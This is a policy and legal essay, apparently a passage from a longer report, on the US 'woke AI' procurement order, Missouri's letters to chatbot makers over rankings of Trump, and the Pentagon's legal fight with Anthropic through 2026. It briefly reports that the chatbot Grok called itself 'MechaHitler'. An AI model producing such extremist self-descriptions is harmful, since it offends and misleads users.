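The magazine credited Anthropic for publishing its principles. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher at the Cato Institute, considered xAI the bigger problem because it had released little about Grok's values. When Reason's writer asked Grok for its "first principles", it replied that xAI had no definitive public list. Earlier that month, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Chilson thought it "highly unlikely" that these models' internal settings would endanger national security, and expected the Pentagon to compare the four and drop the weak ones. The article ends by recommending only that the government pay close attention to whether its models are properly aligned.

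None of this amounts to a call for the order. Yet a model that puts American values first is not neutral, and someone in the government would have to decide what those values are. Reason did not address that problem, which is surprising for a libertarian magazine, though its argument was limited to the Defense Department.

Other free-market writers were divided. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan* credits Trump for trying to purge ideological bias from purchasing and DEI from the risk framework. Mittelsteadt, commenting for the Cato Institute, was much more critical than he was in Reason. He called objectivity "elusive" in philosophy and said that technical efforts to contain perceived bias had not yet worked. He also predicted that American companies would lose foreign customers, who would not want models shaped by another government's whims.

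Grok's behavior supports Mittelsteadt's technical point. Musk set out to build an "anti-woke" chatbot, but Roose, in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, described it as sometimes far-right and sometimes liberal. Some of its answers, for example, have stated that human-made climate change is real. If an owner cannot reliably give a chatbot the slant he wants, vendors will struggle to promise that their models have no slant.

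Analysts at the Reason Foundation objected that the Action Plan departs from "a purely free market approach" by giving agencies broad discretion on politically sensitive matters, such as ending contracts for software that promotes progressive climate policy. The example is slightly inaccurate, because the plan's climate clause is about the risk framework, not contracts. But the order refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI", so an official could add climate policy to the list. R Street argued that definitions will shift from one administration to the next and that each party will target the speech it dislikes. It quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, as saying that officials deciding what the principles mean in practice is "where things always get hairy".

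### May a government buy only neutral chatbots?

The case for the order's legality starts from the government's position as a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters or answer the public is paying for words it will use as its own, and the First Amendment doesn't require it to pay for words it doesn't want. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded in Lawfare that the order is "likely constitutional" and its principles are reasonable "if imperfectly articulated". Eugene Volokh excerpted this conclusion without comment in *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy at reason.com, so the post doesn't show whether he or the magazine agrees. Rozenshtein also described the order as a mix of "MAGA rhetoric and technocratic policy". That description is fair, since the order begins by complaining about AI-generated images of Vikings and ends with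 provisions on disclosing system prompts.

Some of the order's harshest critics accept much of the legal argument. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Incredibly Stupid* classes the order as incredibly stupid but says it probably doesn't violate the First Amendment. R Street thought a conflict with the amendment unlikely because the order does not directly regulate how anyone makes or uses a model, but called government judgments about ideological bias a "dangerous precedent". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, agrees that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoint, but denies that the government may use this power to influence what everyone else can get.

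The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. The Court held that the government may decide what its program pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government forbid abortion counseling in family-planning projects it funded because grantees could still offer it separately. Both cases concern grants, and the government probably has at least as much freedom when it buys a product for its own use.

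Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, nevertheless told Roose that the administration's approach looked like unconstitutional "jawboning", or informal pressure by officials on companies to change what they publish. In her account, the government threatens to withhold money from companies whose outputs it calls biased. That description fits the Action Plan's wording about developers better than it fits the order. An agency that rejects a model for giving it slanted answers is choosing a product. Lakier's argument is much stronger if the agency rejects the model because of what the company's chatbot tells the public.

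The strongest evidence for Lakier comes from a supporter of the order. City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, published a defense by a writer who had helped David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, define "woke AI". The writer argues that every developer builds values into its models, so the government is entitled to choose among them, and companies remain free to pick any ideology they like. But the writer also describes the theory behind the order as using federal contracts to "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". That is close to the purpose EFF considers forbidden, though one adviser's article does not prove what Trump intended, and the adviser may have been boasting.

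### A vendor with one model

Suppose a company offers the same chatbot to the public and to a federal agency. It has instructed the chatbot to mention systemic racism whenever a user asks why incomes differ between racial groups. The agency's lawyers ask whether this complies with the order.

The easiest response for a company is disclosure. If the instruction is in the system prompt, the company can publish it, argue that users can readily find the judgment, and leave the public chatbot unchanged. GSA's March draft omitted the order's exception, which would have closed off this option. The final clause mostly drops the ban on ideological judgments, so disclosure is less necessary.

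The company could also write a separate system prompt for the agency, which takes little work. Companies already make special versions of their models for government. Reason's Pentagon article cites a report that Claude's government models have looser guardrails than the public ones. This resembles the arrangement in *Rust*, where speech within the government's program could differ from speech outside it.

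If the company has trained the habit into the model itself, a second prompt may not remove it reliably, so the company would have to train, test and maintain a second model. It might instead change its single model for everybody. The public would then get different answers because of a federal purchase, although no contract term required it. EFF means this when it warns that features added to win contracts "roll down to the user".

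A court would probably treat that as the company's own commercial decision unless evidence showed that officials had sought it. EFF's argument is therefore a stronger policy objection than a legal one. EFF also fears that companies would abandon work that makes models more accurate. It notes that people of color make up less than half of American prisoners, but 80 percent of one image generator's pictures of inmates showed darker skin. Fixing that error would serve truth-seeking, but a vendor worried about the word "DEI" might not correct it.

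The fee of $0.42 per agency gives vendors no reason to change their public models, but Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million do, and vendors may hope for larger ones later. Mittelsteadt's warning about foreign customers is a reason to keep a separate federal version instead. Large developers can afford one more easily than startups can, so small vendors probably face the most pressure to change their public chatbots.

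The constitutional problem would be clearest if the company offered a compliant federal version and the agency refused it because of its public version. The agency would then be using a contract to control speech outside the contract, which the Court's 2013 decision forbids. But Lakier, surprised by "how easily these powerful companies have folded", doubted that any company would sue over the order. Anthropic has since fought the Pentagon in court over a different dispute.

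## Officials' pressure on AI companies outside the purchasing rules

Officials can also pressure an AI company as regulators, without buying anything from it. Two weeks before Trump signed the "woke AI" order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, did this over a list of presidents.

### Missouri's letters

MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Several put Trump last. In July 2025, Bailey's office sent demand letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

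In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) cites Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives as proof that the chatbot's ranking of him disregards "objective historical facts". Bailey claims authority under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's law against false advertising and other deceptive sales practices. He asks whether Microsoft has ever designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, and whether it has reason to believe they do so in practice. He also wants every document on the training data, weighting or design that led the chatbot to rank Trump "unfavorably".

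Bailey's letter complained about accuracy but was itself careless. It says that three chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, put Trump last. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* lists the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. Both lists can't be right, so Bailey may have told Microsoft to explain an answer that its chatbot never gave.

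### Brown's reply in Reason

Brown (2025) responded to Bailey on July 14 in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*. The article shows what Brown, a senior editor at Reason, thinks of officials who want neutral chatbots. It is not a judgment of Trump's policy, because it concerns a state official and came out nine days before the "woke AI" order.

Bailey had called the rankings "censorship targeted at our President". Brown replies that the First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company cannot illegally censor a president. She adds that Bailey was trying to suppress the chatbots' own speech, and that the chatbots had not suppressed anything Trump said. She also argues that any ranking of presidents is an opinion, because it depends on the values of whoever makes it, and that no law requires companies to be politically neutral. People who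 dislike a chatbot's politics can complain, boycott it or use another, as conservatives did when they left Twitter for Gab and Parler.

Bailey also hinted that the companies might lose a federal "safe harbor" if their chatbots gave biased answers. He meant Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites and their users from most liability for content that someone else created. It protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts something defamatory. Brown concedes that applying the law to chatbots is tricky, since they generate content as well as pass it on. But the protection does not depend on neutrality. A company that created the content is liable only if the content breaks a law, and no law forbids an unflattering opinion of Trump, so the companies did not need Section 230 to protect them for expressing one.

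Brown doubts that Bailey expected to win a case. She thinks he wanted to burden companies with work because their products say things he dislikes, and perhaps to find embarrassing material in their files. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, made the same point in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, saying that officials can use internal emails to shame a company into changing its policies even if they never sue.

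Brown is less convincing when she argues that companies have too much money at risk to deliberately train chatbots against Trump, an idea she calls "laughable." The financial risk makes a crude instruction to insult him unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller political choices. Reason itself complained about some of Anthropic's political choices a week later.

### Could consumer law reach a biased chatbot?

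Jawboning is legal while officials only try to persuade. The Supreme Court explained where it becomes illegal in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to gun groups. According to the NRA, she also privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over regulatory violations if it stopped doing business with such groups. The Court ruled unanimously that an official may not threaten legal action, directly or through hints, in order to punish or suppress speech. It held only that the NRA had plausibly alleged such coercion. (Platformer describes the ruling as a finding that New York had acted improperly, which goes too far.)

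Courts consider the official's wording, the official's power over the target, any mention of consequences, and whether the target felt threatened. Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance", but he had the power to sue under the merchandising act and mentioned the loss of immunity. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that he could not threaten a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, also called the letters jawboning. They and Brown pointed out that Missouri had sued the Biden administration for pressuring social media companies in this way. The Supreme Court threw out that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

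Brown hardly addresses Bailey's best argument, which concerns false advertising. She accepts that protecting consumers from deception is an attorney general's job, but writes that it "doesn't actually matter" whether a company advertises its chatbot's output as neutral fact. She is right about Section 230, but the advertising does matter under the merchandising act, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If a company promised customers a chatbot without political bias and secretly instructed it to disparage Republicans, Missouri could sue over the promise. The company could then keep the chatbot's slant as long as it stopped advertising neutrality.

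Bailey did not make that case. His letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisements. Its line that "we're supposed to believe" chatbots deliver facts free from bias is Bailey's description of the companies' claims, not a statement by Microsoft. The ranking isn't evidence of deceit either, since any chatbot that answers the question has to put somebody last. His questions about political design would suit a real investigation of false advertising, but his demand for records on Trump's rank targets the opinion itself. Bailey also sent no letter to xAI, where an official worried about chatbots and antisemitism might have started, since its chatbot Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" that month.

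No lawsuit followed, according to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, or FIRE. Bailey left office later in 2025 for a senior post at the FBI, and his successor's website lists the announcement under old press releases. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* says the threat "no doubt put considerable pressure" on OpenAI to revise its chatbot's answers. That is plausible, but FIRE gives no example of an answer that changed. Brown had predicted that such efforts would be "fruitless", and this one won nothing in court. How much work it made for the companies is unknown.

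### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which held one of the Pentagon contracts that Reason examined in July 2025, let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. It prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block either prohibited use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

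In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. Otherwise, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Huddleston had warned about this kind of reuse of the act when she criticized Biden's reliance on it.

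Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

In 2025 David Sacks, an administration official, accused Anthropic of building "woke AI", and Amodei publicly defended the company against the charge of ideological bias, as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt describe. By February 2026, officials were using the label for Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, according to Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026). This use of the term goes well beyond the "woke AI" order, which concerns a model's answers. A politically neutral chatbot could still come with a contract that forbids using it to spy on Americans. In *When Anthropic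 and the Pentagon Went to War*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2026) considers the charge of wokeness valid "in some ways". But he points out that the Pentagon then got rid of testing requirements that could have uncovered such bias.

### Reason takes Anthropic's side

Reason's writers never argued that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. Brown (2026), in *Pentagon to Anthropic*, wrote before the deadline that ending the contract would be "disappointing but not outrageous". She objected to the threats, and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who found it incoherent to treat one company as both a security risk and a supplier so vital that the government must commandeer its product. Brown admitted that Hegseth had not said he wanted Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. She was more worried by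 the idea that a contractor isn't allowed to set any limits.

Tuccille (2026), in *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, argued that, as a general rule, sellers may attach conditions to what they sell, buyers may go elsewhere, and the government may not punish a seller for saying no. As examples from outside AI, he cited Barrett Firearms, which won't sell to agencies in places where civilians can't own large-bore guns, and Home Depot, which for years refused federal business to avoid the bureaucracy.

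The magazine was less sure about Anthropic's constitutional claim. The company sued on March 9, arguing among other things that the government had punished it for protected speech. In *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?*, Brown (2026) called the government's response an "absurd and bullying overreaction" but described the grounds of the suit as "interesting—and controversial".

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) said the ruling "confirms" that Anthropic is no such risk. A preliminary injunction can't confirm that, since it rests on a judge's view of who is likely to win. Brown (2026), in *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*, was more careful, writing that Lin had found strong evidence "for now".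 But Brown also wrote that the designation would have barred every federal agency and contractor from dealing with Anthropic, a ban that came from Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The law behind the designation lets the defense secretary exclude a company only from supplying certain sensitive national security systems. Much of Reason's argument is therefore against a ban the law never allowed, and Reason says less about a designation kept within legal limits.

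Officials also put pressure on Anthropic through export controls, which took Claude Fable offline in June. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic employees on work visas, and the company couldn't comply immediately without shutting everyone out. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, quotes the complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

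### The government's case and two rulings

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations, and of questioning how the military had used its technology in one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made the argument more temperately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a mission-critical system will be available.

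By Michael's account, Anthropic told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit, and a commander may not have time for that. This serious concern is a very good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a potential saboteur.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The District Court applied a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, which it based on the company's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated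 against protected speech. She also cited an email about the contract in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that Hegseth had issued a parallel designation under a different statute. That court heard the challenge to it and in April declined to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order, in which the judges trace the designation to Anthropic's refusal. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to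 the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that Hegseth had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution.

Differences between the statutes may explain part of the conflict. The 2018 law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the courts also disagree about the Constitution, which the differences between the statutes don't explain. The evidence about motive favors Anthropic, since officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to have kept negotiating to buy the product. It is harder to decide how far judges should defer to the Pentagon about military risk. The appeals court deferred to Hegseth much more than Lin did.

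Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

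### What a model says and how it may be used

Bailey, a state official, relied on consumer-protection law to object to what chatbots said about a president. Trump and Hegseth had federal power over military suppliers and objected to a limit on how the military could use a model. The First Amendment applies more directly to Bailey's letters, because a government may not dictate opinions about a president under any statute, whereas a contract term about weapons isn't obviously speech. Anthropic's constitutional claim depends on showing that officials punished it for arguing in public. If it had refused privately, it would have had to rely mainly on the limits in the procurement laws.

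The companies also had very different amounts at stake. Bailey asked for documents, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft would not comment to Platformer on his letters. The Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts, and the company told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic had far more reason to sue, so the courts have had to decide its free-speech case and have never heard the easier case over Bailey's letters.
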